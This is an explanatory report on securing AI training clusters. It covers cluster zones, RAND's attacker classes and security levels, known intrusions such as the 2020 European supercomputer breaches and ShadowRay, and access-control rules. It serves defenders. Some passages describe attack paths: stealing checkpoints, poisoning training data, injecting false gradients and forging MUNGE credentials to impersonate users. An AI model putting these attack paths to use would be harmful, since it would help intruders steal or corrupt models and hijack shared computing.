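# Cybersecurity of High-Performance Computing Clusters Used for AI Training

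## What an AI training cluster consists of and what needs protecting

A high-performance computing (HPC) cluster consists of many computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network so that they can work together on large parallel jobs. Scientists use these clusters to run simulations that no single computer could finish. An AI training cluster is an HPC cluster used to train large AI models. It contains many accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that perform the training arithmetic and do most of the cluster's work. Securing the cluster means preventing unauthorized people from copying or changing what is on it, or shutting it down.

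Training produces a large file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without paying for the training, so a training cluster is a target for theft as well as the misuse and sabotage that threaten any large shared computer.

Much of the public vocabulary for the subject comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that writes technical standards. Its *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a generic cluster into four zones and describes the threats to each. In May 2026, NIST published 60 safeguards tailored to such systems (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft released for public comment in July, redraws the zones for AI data centres, which it finds differ from scientific machines in hardware,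 software and storage.

### From the chip to the building

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes one cluster in unusual detail. The developer Upstage used the cluster, which Lablup's software managed, to train a language model with 102 billion parameters in the second half of 2025. It has 63 nodes, 60 for training and three as spares. Each node is a server with CPUs, 2 TiB of main memory and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, for a total of 504 GPUs. Each GPU has 192 GB of its own memory. During training, the GPUs' memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results.

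Larger developers use far more GPUs. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the first stage of training the language model Beam used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days.

GPUs that sit close together exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between chips. In Lablup's cluster, NVLink joins the eight GPUs of one node at 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU. The rack-scale design that Reflection used extends the link to a whole cabinet. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes one such rack, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 processors on 18 trays, with nine more trays of switches between them. Both layouts are in current use. The cluster in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has eight GPUs to an NVLink group, so communication among more than eight GPUs has to cross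 the outer network. Keeping traffic inside a cabinet also helps security a little, because the traffic passes through fewer cables and switches that somebody could tamper with.

Operators connect racks with either InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers, or Ethernet with remote direct memory access (RDMA), known as RoCE. RDMA lets one node read or write another node's memory without involving the other node's processor. On the Microsoft Azure cluster in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026), each GPU has its own network card for this purpose. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs needs several buildings, and both *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describe a single RoCE network that spans neighbouring buildings.

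Training data and saved models need storage outside the compute nodes. A parallel file system spreads files over many servers so that thousands of processes can read and write at once. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes one with metadata servers, which track where files are stored, object storage servers, which deliver their contents, and separate nodes for administration. Object storage, the other common kind, has no folders. Its two basic operations are storing an object and retrieving it. Guo and Tomlinson note that it holds vast amounts of raw text, images and video at relatively low cost.

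The last two parts of the cluster are small but important to an intruder. The scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, is the software that assigns jobs to nodes. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's board that can control the server independently of its operating system. An administrator can use the BMC to restart a dead server, change how the server boots, or load new firmware, the software built into the hardware.

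Because a BMC gives so much control, operators attach it to a management network that only administrators may access. Lablup's cluster uses physically separate networks for computing traffic (InfiniBand), storage traffic (RoCE) and management traffic (plain Ethernet), which Lablup says is to prevent them from interfering with each other. Guo and colleagues recommend the same separation as a form of access control, so it serves both performance and security, though the two goals don't always align.

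### Four zones and their borders

The zones of SP 800-223 group these parts by function.

| Zone | What runs there | Who normally enters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | Users and administrators, from outside networks |
| Management | Scheduler, user directory, configuration and system images, logs, monitoring | Administrators with privileged accounts; users can only send requests to services such as the scheduler |
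| Computing | Compute nodes, their accelerators and the fast network | Users' jobs, once the scheduler has placed them |
| Data storage | Parallel file systems and archives; in AI data centres also object storage | Running jobs, and users by way of the access zone |

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. An administrator typically logs in there first and then passes a second check, often at a hardened machine, to reach the management zone.

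The zones in the table describe where things run, but they are less separate than they look, and a site still has to enforce the boundaries between them. Guo and colleagues warn that root (administrator) access on one compute node may amount to root access on every system in the cluster, depending on how the site has configured it. Storage has a similar weakness because most HPC file systems rely on the operating system of each connected node to enforce who may read what. A rogue machine that connects to the file system therefore controls all the data on it, whatever the permissions on individual files. For the same reason, Guo and colleagues consider it impossible to effectively separate administrative privileges on storage from those on the computing it supports.

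### One training job, from login to export

The accounts by Lablup and Reflection together cover most of the path that a job takes through these zones.

A training run begins in the access zone, where an engineer logs in, adjusts the training code and its settings, and submits the job. Login nodes are shared, so one user can often see the commands other users run and the jobs they submit. An intruder with the engineer's credentials can reach the code, the settings, the job queue and every file the account can open.

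The request then goes to the scheduler. Lablup's scheduler grants a job all the nodes it asked for or none of them, because a run that started with only some of its nodes would lock up. Reflection's scheduler ranks all workloads in a strict order and evicts or moves lower-ranked ones to make room for higher-ranked ones. A scheduler runs with high privileges because it starts processes on behalf of every user. An intruder who takes it over may gain those privileges, and with them access to other users' jobs and the records of those jobs.

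The management zone centrally controls the software on the nodes. On some clusters, the nodes have no system disk and fetch their operating system over the network each time they start. Guo and colleagues point out that these system images may contain secrets such as login keys. An intruder who read an image could use those secrets to gain access to other machines, and altering the image would put the intruder's software on every node that boots from it.

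Data loading follows. Reflection kept its prepared text in a commercial cloud's object storage and copied it to a file system beside the cluster for the training run. On Lablup's cluster, reads surged to about 230 GB per second across all nodes at the start of a session, and each node read about 200 GB over about 25 minutes. After that, the storage network carried almost no traffic. An intruder in the storage zone can copy the training data at this stage or, with write access, change what the model will learn. The intruder's extra reads would probably not stand out during the surge.

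Training itself then begins, repeating the same basic step for weeks. Each GPU processes its share of the data and computes gradients, which are the corrections that would slightly improve the model's predictions. The nodes combine their gradients over the fast network in an operation called all-reduce, and every copy of the model applies the same correction before the next step begins. One slow node delays all the others because each step needs gradients from every node.

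An intruder on a single compute node would find different amounts of the model depending on how the developer has divided it. Upstage spread its model's state across groups of ten nodes and ran six such groups in parallel. Each node stored roughly a tenth of the state, but it also had to fetch the other parts in turn to do its calculations. The intruder could also feed false gradients into the all-reduce, which would affect every copy of the model. Detection is hard because RDMA traffic may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the protections it enforces.

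The job regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy from which an interrupted run can resume. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days, usually one every two and a quarter hours. Storage in use grew by about 510 terabytes over the same period, mostly because checkpoints accumulated. Someone who can read that file system can get many versions of a nearly finished model without breaking into a GPU.

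Beam then went through about four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. This stage spread the weights to more machines, because after each update the trainer sent the new weights to inference servers, which run the model to produce its attempts. These servers had between 3.9 and 5.4 times as many GPUs as the trainer, so most of the GPUs with a copy of the weights in memory were not training the model. The model's commands ran separately in sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code) spread over more than 20 clusters, two cloud providers and four regions. An intruder on an inference server could reach the current weights, while one in a sandbox could reach the tasks and the model's work on them.

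In the last stage, export, Reflection converted the finished model into two more compact number formats that need less memory to run, so the complete model existed in three forms. On a cluster that follows the NIST pattern, such files leave through a data transfer node in the access zone. Sites often give these nodes a special network design instead of an ordinary firewall, which would slow them down. An intruder who reaches the node finds the weights already packed, on a machine that routinely sends out very large files. How long the theft takes depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the connection.

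### What there is to lose

The weights are the most obvious asset to protect, but a thief who stole a checkpoint could also resume the training run, given the code and enough hardware. Reflection's checkpoints hold the weights, the optimizer state (the running figures that the training algorithm uses to scale its corrections), and the run's position in the training data.

Training data costs money to collect and clean. For reinforcement learning alone, Reflection started with several million tasks, some bought from vendors at prices it calls expensive, and filtered them down to nearly one million. Code and methods take up much less space than data. For example, Reflection ran a series of experiments to choose the data mixture that would teach Beam to handle long documents, and settled on 50% natural long texts, 15% synthetic ones and 35% material from earlier stages. An attacker could copy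 those three numbers in a moment, and limits on how much data may leave a cluster do little to protect them.

Compute time is an asset too. Beam's first stage used about 3.2 million GPU-hours (6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days). People can steal compute time by running their own jobs or waste it by making someone else's job fail.

Security engineers sort possible harms by what the owner loses. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads data without authorization, as when an intruder copies a checkpoint from the file system. The copying doesn't interrupt the training run, so the developer may never find out. How long data must stay confidential varies. Reflection released Beam's weights to the public, so the weights had to be secret only until then, but their integrity still mattered afterwards to everyone who downloaded them.

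Integrity means that data and programs are what their owners think they are. If an intruder slips doctored records into the training data, the job may finish on time and produce a model with a fault the intruder chose. Guo and Tomlinson list this attack, called data poisoning, among the major threats. Hardware can do similar damage without an adversary through silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result and raises no error.

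Availability means that the machine works when its users need it. Lablup describes a case in which availability was lost with no attacker involved. When Upstage first went up to 60 nodes, loading the data took more than eight hours. The nodes were sending so many small, scattered reads that they overwhelmed the storage servers that keep track of files, although each node's traffic looked normal by itself. After the teams reorganised the files and retuned the storage, loading took less than eight minutes. Since a legitimate job could cause this by accident, a malicious user with ordinary rights could presumably do it on purpose.

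Protecting one of these properties can weaken another. Frequent checkpoints improve availability because less work is lost in a crash, but each checkpoint kept on disk is another copy of the model to protect. Operators also cannot always tell an accidental failure from sabotage. Of the 21 node failures that Lablup examined, four had no known cause.

### Why office security fits badly

Companies protect office computers by installing antivirus software, keeping a list of approved programs and restarting the machines at night for updates. In *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, a talk to supercomputer users, Guo (2024) listed three standard US government safeguards that practitioners had called inapplicable or unreasonable on their systems. These were a complete inventory of the machine's software, a ban on programs that users install themselves, and antivirus scanning,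 which the volume of storage rules out.

That last rule conflicts with the purpose of a cluster. Researchers constantly write, modify and recompile their own programs, which often depend on other software. Guo and colleagues mention a data-mining package that depends on 150 other pieces of software. Administrators can't treat every unknown program as suspicious, as an office could, because most programs on a cluster are unknown to them when they first run.

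Long training jobs also make it hard to install updates. Restarting one node interrupts the run on all of them, and on Lablup's cluster loading the last checkpoint took a median of 31 minutes. But a training run of several weeks is in practice a chain of shorter sessions, and an operator could install urgent fixes between them rather than wait weeks for the run to end. Lablup recorded 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days, about three a day, and among the hardware failures it traced, the longest-running session had lasted just under seven days. Fear of side effects may be a better reason to delay updates. Upstage had persistent compatibility problems with software on its new GPUs, and an engineer who has got 60 nodes to work together will be reluctant to change a driver mid-run.

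Performance affects every security decision, because the whole job runs only as fast as its slowest node. A security program that slows one node by a few per cent may slow all of them. This is a reason to avoid heavy tools, but not to give up monitoring. Lablup ran four monitoring programs on each node and collected readings every 30 seconds throughout, and the GPUs stayed more than 99% busy during stable training. Its engineers wanted to catch hardware faults, but similar readings could plausibly help detect intruders.

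Diskless nodes also cause problems for security products, many of which rely on scanning a local disk or copying it as evidence after a break-in. Restarting a node erases anything an intruder left only in memory, but it also loads a fresh copy of the system, which is clean provided that nobody has tampered with the image.

These points do not apply equally to every node. Login nodes behave much like ordinary company servers, and Guo and colleagues expect ordinary security tools to work on them. They advise sorting the nodes into external, internal and backend groups and choosing safeguards for each group separately, to keep the heaviest checks off the training machines.

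## Who attacks these clusters, and what known intrusions show

How much protection a training cluster needs depends on who wants to get into it. Safeguards that stop a hobbyist scanning the internet for badly configured machines may hardly delay a foreign intelligence service. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has proposed a scale for specifying the type of attacker.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for systems that would withstand such attacks.

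| Class | Comparable to | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; indiscriminate mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
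| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with a state's resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a state capable of an OC5 operation will spend much less on most of its targets. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it cites a press report that US agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 operations are much rarer. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations, which is less than the maximum budget for a single OC5 operation.

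The budgets cover only what an attacker spends on the operation itself. States build tools and infrastructure over many years and reuse them, so attacking one more company costs them far less than developing the tools did.

OC3 includes both employees with a grudge and criminal gangs, which have little in common. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the safeguards only partly overlap.

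### What a security level claims

A security level describes which attackers a cluster could withstand. A cluster at SL3, for example, would probably defeat a crime syndicate or a malicious employee. RAND also gives a benchmark for each level, which is a list of security measures, but meeting the benchmark is different from reaching the level. A company could adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still lose its model weights because of one misconfigured server. Another company might stop the same attackers by different means. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

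The claims also become more tentative at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

General security frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, have moved away from fixed levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this is reasonable when a company risks mainly its own money. But two companies can then interpret "robust" very differently, which matters more if a theft would harm the public. RAND acknowledges that under fixed levels, a company may work through the list and neglect the weaknesses particular to it.

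RAND's security levels concern the theft of model weights. RAND did not study sabotage of a model or loss of service, so a high level is little direct evidence that a cluster is protected against someone corrupting a training run or stealing computing time. The SL2 threat model also leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the scale to the methods and design knowledge behind a model. It kept the same five classes of attacker but set separate levels of protection, because a company can lock weights on a few servers but can't do the same with what its researchers know. A developer could therefore aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

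### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts there, and four were independent experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half had therefore worked at the companies whose security was under discussion, so they knew the systems well but were not outsiders.

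The team then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. The nine categories range from running unauthorised code to bribery and armed break-ins. A vector qualified if the team found evidence of successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it nascent but likely, or if several of them testified to real cases that were not public. The vast majority had real precedents. Those precedents come from digital systems in general, so they show that a technique works but not that anyone has used it against an AI training cluster.

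Next, the experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, assuming a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. The benchmark for each class's level included the safeguards against every vector that scored above 1 for that class. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, which is one reason SL4 requires so much more than SL3.

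Each score applies to a single operation, so a low score is less reassuring for a company that many people attack. If each attempt had a hypothetical 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed is about 64%.

The scores are rounded judgements, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as stray radio emissions, and about whether states have a large supply of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker. SL1 to SL3 are therefore better supported than SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for defence against states.

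### The European intrusions of May 2020

The best-documented attack on HPC clusters dates from 2020. On 11 May, the team that ran ARCHER, the UK's main academic supercomputer, blocked all logins after what it called a security exploitation of the login nodes, SecurityWeek reported. Jobs already running or queued continued. Other centres also reported incidents, including the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, the Technical University in Dresden, a cluster in Freiburg and the Swiss national centre, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*.

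The intruders moved between centres with stolen credentials for Secure Shell (SSH), the usual program for logging in to a remote Linux machine. SSH users can replace passwords with a pair of keys. They keep the private key and put a copy of the public key on every machine they want to enter. Davenport (2026) led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had about 400 users. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, he explains that SSH lets users leave a private key without a passphrase and keeps a list of the machines they have visited, so an intruder who takes over one account may find both the key and the addresses where it works. The administrators at those addresses hold only the public key and can't tell whether the private key has a passphrase.

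Academic researchers made the problem worse by holding accounts on multiple systems. They typically start on a small university cluster and work up to national machines, and the most active users keep as many accounts as they can. Davenport says there was strong evidence that the attack reached Germany before the UK, where it probably entered through ARCHER.

Bath's assessment of its intrusion changed in about a day. On the afternoon of 12 May, the team found that one account had onward access to Balena. At about six that evening, the system administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root access, and Davenport approved a temporary stop on outgoing connections. By the next afternoon, the administrator believed that the intruders had compromised the machine, and the team took it offline. That night, other UK centres passed on the traces an intruder had left: a hidden program that gave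 root access and another that was probably for altering log files.

Balena stayed offline until 22 May. The team decided to bring it back without knowing which flaw had given the intruders root access, so they couldn't be sure that the updates had fixed it. Davenport thinks the flaw was probably a zero-day, and writes that people without access to classified information still don't know what it was.

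The disruption also affected machines with no proven intrusion. The operators of Isambard, a regional UK machine, found no evidence that anyone had got in or gained higher privileges, but they still took it offline. They brought one part back with scrambled passwords and compulsory new keys, as HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record. ARCHER had been closed for a week when Duo, a security company, reported on the recovery. ARCHER's users would afterwards need both a password and a key with a passphrase, according to ESET (2020).

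The attackers' motive remains unclear. The response team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published an analysis of two possibly related incidents. As quoted by Duo, the team described attackers who moved between academic centres in China, Europe and North America to mine cryptocurrency. In at least one case, the mining ran only at night to avoid detection. EGI (2020) had no evidence at the time that data centres in its own federation were among the victims.

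Davenport and some colleagues doubted that mining was the real purpose and thought it might be camouflage. Their doubt is reasonable, because an unknown way to gain root access is valuable, and mining with ordinary processors is a poor use of it. But the miners and the people who entered Balena may also have been separate groups with no connection. Davenport told his university at the time that there was no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything.

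Some intruders on HPC clusters had interests other than mining. The security company ESET (2021) found Kobalos, a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system), on such clusters. The intruders who installed it also replaced the SSH program on the victim's machine with one that stole credentials. ESET called the mining incidents "perhaps unrelated", according to Help Net Security's *Linux malware backdoors supercomputers*. The article also lists a large Asian internet provider and a North American security company among the victims.

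The 2020 attackers are hard to place on RAND's scale. Using an unprotected key takes so little skill that an OC2 attacker could do it. A zero-day and a campaign across several countries suggest OC3 or higher, if one group did all of it.

### Ray clusters open to the internet

Attackers of AI clusters have sometimes needed no credentials. Ray is open-source software that does some of a scheduler's work by spreading AI workloads over many machines. By default, anyone who could reach a Ray cluster's job interface could send it code to run. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, considered this a design choice because it expected users to keep Ray inside a trusted network, but some users left it open to the internet.

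In March 2024, the security company Oligo disclosed ShadowRay, its name for a campaign against these clusters that it traced back to September 2023. The attackers ran cryptocurrency miners on other people's accelerators. The clusters also held passwords for databases and keys to cloud accounts, so the possible loss was much larger than the electricity and computing time.

Oligo described a successor, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025. The attackers exploited the same weakness, but this time they used Ray's ability to distribute jobs to spread their software across a victim's nodes. They also limited how much processing power the miners took to avoid detection, much as an attacker in 2020 mined only at night.

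These attacks were far easier to carry out than the 2020 root exploit. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exploiting misconfiguration and exposed credentials as feasible even for OC1 attackers. Ordinary access control would have stopped most of them, and an operator without it gains little from more elaborate defences elsewhere.

### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding used his access as a Google software engineer to copy confidential files to a personal cloud account for about a year from May 2022. During that time, he was secretly involved with two technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade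 secrets.

Google lost designs in this case, not a model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) cites the theft because most people regard Google as a leader in security. Under RAND's scheme, Ding belongs to OC3, a category of attackers whose access makes up for their lack of money and staff.

The case also fits the views of the experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who ranked human sources above technical attacks as a threat to a developer's methods. An engineer can also reveal some of what they know in conversation. The most helpful safeguards would therefore be to limit who can see each design and to monitor what employees do with the files they are allowed to open.

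### Compute, secrets and control

The attackers' most visible gain was computing time, both in the 2020 cryptocurrency mining attacks and in the two ShadowRay campaigns. Miners can make money from any processor they can reach, so they don't need to know whose cluster it is. The next most visible gain was secrets. Ding took designs, and the people behind Kobalos took credentials, which are valuable mainly for the access they give. The malicious package that posed as a component of the training library PyTorch in 2022 also collected secrets from the machines that installed it.

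An intruder's control of a cluster is harder to count as a loss, because the intruder may never use it. Root access to a cluster would have allowed the 2020 attackers to read or change other people's research, whether or not they did. An attacker who can submit jobs to someone else's Ray cluster could do the same. None of these cases includes a confirmed attempt to alter a model during training, but an intruder who began by mining cryptocurrency could have sold the same access to someone who wanted to alter one.

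### Has anyone stolen a frontier model from its cluster?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder copying a frontier model's weights out of a training cluster, but weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the company had shared the model with outsiders before someone posted it online.

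A lack of reported thefts is more reassuring if a theft would probably have come to light. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone initially sees a 20% chance that a theft has taken place. If 90% of thefts would stay secret, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to about 18%. If 20% would stay secret, it should fall to about 5%.

The nine-in-ten assumption seems closer to the truth for the most capable states. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. A state that ran a stolen model on its own machines would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

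The lack of reported thefts is better evidence against theft by criminals, because they would probably want to sell the weights, demand a ransom or show off, and each of those makes discovery more likely. The Meta and Mistral leaks became known because copies appeared in public.

Disclosure is also weak. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Dedicated systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence ranked second in importance, after a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, and they declare that some of the paper's recommendations could bring the company business. That interest matters less for incident sharing than for the paper's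 proposals on audits and red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to test it.

Even public institutions, which have less commercial reason for secrecy than companies with competitors and investors, shared information badly in 2020. ARCHER's operators learned of the danger from the British branch of the manufacturer Cray, which had heard from Cray's German branch, which had heard from the Jülich centre in Germany. Davenport complains that the UK's regional centres kept what they knew among themselves, which left universities with no link to those centres worse off than Bath.

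### Where the leading developers stand

The clearest public estimate comes from Thiergart, who helps lead a task force of about 40 people that wants American AI companies to be able to deploy SL5. In May 2025 she estimated that most frontier developers were around finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4 and some developers much lower. She said this was her own estimate rather than a published one. It deserves some weight because her work brings her into contact with the companies, but she gave no scoring method and named no company's level.

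The estimate may be generous, because Thiergart said in the same talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, weights should be stored only on servers, so a developer that kept them on laptops had not fully met SL2.

Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's 2024 report, was similarly pessimistic in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), writing that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Like Thiergart, he was arguing for a large effort to reach SL5, and he called for tens of billions of dollars to fund it. That effort looks more necessary if present security looks poor, though neither of them claims that the companies have done nothing.

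The developers' own statements mostly describe aims. As Nevo read it, Google DeepMind's plan at the time was to raise security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover attacks by crime syndicates or insiders. He found no commitment to specific security measures in OpenAI's plan, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents often and may do more than they promise, so his readings don't establish what protection is in place today.

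Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it announced that it had activated its third tier of safeguards. These were meant to stop attackers including organised criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. That aim is close to SL3 but falls somewhat short, because RAND's definition includes insiders.

The newest assessment, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026, is also the vaguest. They wrote that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels for protecting methods, because those levels follow ordinary good practice. They thought companies could likely start on level 3 immediately. But they were describing what is feasible and didn't inspect anyone's systems.

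A developer's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same. RAND's scores reflect what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. Thiergart mentioned that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. If AI lets one person with $10,000 do work that used to take a team, a cluster that once stopped OC2 attackers may no longer stop them.

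## Access control: who may enter which part of the cluster

The intruders who broke into European clusters in 2020 logged in with stolen keys, and the ShadowRay attackers found clusters that anyone on the internet could use without credentials. Access control is meant to prevent both. It involves authentication, authorisation and privilege, any of which can fail on its own.

Authentication establishes who is logging in, and authorisation determines which machines, files and services that person may use. Privilege is the power an account has over the system itself, for example to install software or read other users' files, and the root account has the most.

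A setup guide by MyAccessID UK, a project that helps British research centres adopt a shared academic login, shows how a site can separate authentication from authorisation. A researcher at the University of Bristol signs in with her university account, and the login service passes her name and email address to the site she wants to use. The site then looks up her projects in a separate database and denies her access if she has none there, even though her login succeeded.

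Someone who steals a user's password gets past authentication but can reach only what that user's account is allowed to use. To reach more, the thief needs a permission that is too broad or a software flaw that gives an ordinary account root access.

### Rules for the four zones

The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adapted the US government's standard safeguards to the four zones of a cluster. NIST published the final version under the same title on 4 May 2026, and the wording of individual rules may have changed.

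Under the draft's account management rule (AC-2), an account's role determines which zones it can enter. Users may not enter the management zone, and they may enter the computing zone only on nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. They also may not log in to the storage servers, so they reach their data through a file system mounted on the machines where they work.

Many Slurm clusters enforce the scheduler rule with a small login module on each compute node. The module refuses a user's connection unless she has a job running on that node, and it can end the connection when the job ends. This prevents an intruder with an ordinary account from moving from node to node looking for a model in memory. He can still get a node by submitting his own job, and if that node is shared, the cluster has to rely on isolation between users.

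AC-3 covers movement between zones. In the draft, rights in one zone "may not be automatically cascaded to another zone". This could mean that automatic cascading is prohibited or that it sometimes doesn't happen. A prohibition seems more likely, because the sentence appears as guidance and the draft labels explanatory remarks separately.

Guo and colleagues want users to pass multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, when they enter the cluster. After that, users may connect from node to node without repeating it, unless local policy requires another check at a zone's border. Anyone who switches to a different identity has to authenticate again. This is a sensible compromise, since a parallel job can open connections among hundreds of nodes and nobody could approve each one on a phone.

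Administrators need a second account, without root privileges, for ordinary work. Under AC-6(5), people with root access should not use it to run user-type jobs, although they may use it to schedule maintenance, such as a rolling upgrade. A typical training job loads a lot of outside software, and if an administrator runs the job as root, any malicious package in it also gets root access.

The management zone also has its own entrance. AC-17(4) calls for an approved path, such as a bastion host (a hardened machine), and this path should not overlap with the one users take. Users still need to send requests to the scheduler, which runs in the management zone, so the draft suggests separate networks for those requests and for administrators' logins. An intruder who takes over a login node can then send requests to the scheduler but has no direct route to the machine it runs on.

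### Logging out without hanging the job

Office systems log out idle users because anyone who finds an abandoned session can act as its owner. On a cluster, a user who types nothing may still have work in progress. Suppose an engineer starts a debugging run on 16 nodes and watches it from a terminal. One node finishes its share early and waits for the others, so her session there goes idle. If the system logs her out of that node, it will normally stop the processes that belong to the session. The other 15 nodes then wait for results that never arrive, and the hung job continues to occupy their accelerators.

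Two standard safeguards can cause this. AC-2(5) sets when users must log out, and AC-12 makes the system end sessions automatically. The draft relaxes both controls where jobs run and treats repeated authentication (IA-11) in much the same way.

| Zone | Idle sessions | Repeated authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The site sets the limit, generally longer than in an office | Needs careful thought, because login nodes support long sessions |
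| Management | No special allowance | Normal rules apply |
| Computing | No logout while the user's job is running | Needs careful thought, because it would disrupt jobs |
| Data storage | No special allowance | Compulsory for administrators; users need no further check once inside the cluster |

Longer sessions give a thief more time, so Guo and colleagues suggest a screen lock where a site controls its users' own computers. They also add a limit on simultaneous interactive sessions (AC-10), which a computing site may set higher than an office would.

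A better approach is to separate the login session from the running process. Programs such as tmux and GNU Screen keep a process running on the cluster after its owner disconnects, so the owner can return to it later. The site can then end idle logins without interrupting anyone's work.

*Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) guide for users of its AI supercomputer, allows people to open several tmux windows but forbids leaving a session running after they disconnect. The centre's login credentials expire after 12 hours, but a persistent session would keep an authenticated connection open indefinitely. Users must submit long jobs to Slurm as batch jobs, which run without anyone logged in. The shell also closes after 24 hours without input.

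Both approaches prevent the hanging job. Batch jobs are safer for training runs because the work continues and no open session remains for an intruder to take over. The Bristol rule is less convenient for interactive debugging over several days, which seems to be the case the NIST draft was written for.

### How the cluster's services recognise each other

Many requests inside a cluster come from programs. When the scheduler sends a node a request to start a job as a particular user, the node needs a way to verify that the request is genuine.

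Some sites let nodes connect to each other using SSH keys stored in users' home directories. Because every node usually mounts the same home directories, an intruder who copies a key on one node can use it on the rest.

Slurm often relies on a small service called MUNGE. When a user submits a job, MUNGE on the login node writes a short credential containing her numeric user ID and seals it with a secret key. MUNGE on the receiving machine checks the seal with its own copy of the key. Every host in the cluster must have the same key, according to *Authentication Plugins*, part of the documentation by Slurm's developer, SchedMD.

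This arrangement is simple and fast, but any machine that can check a credential can also forge one. On a cluster of 1,000 nodes, an intruder could steal the ability to impersonate anyone from at least 1,000 places. This is one way root access on a single compute node can turn into control of the whole cluster.

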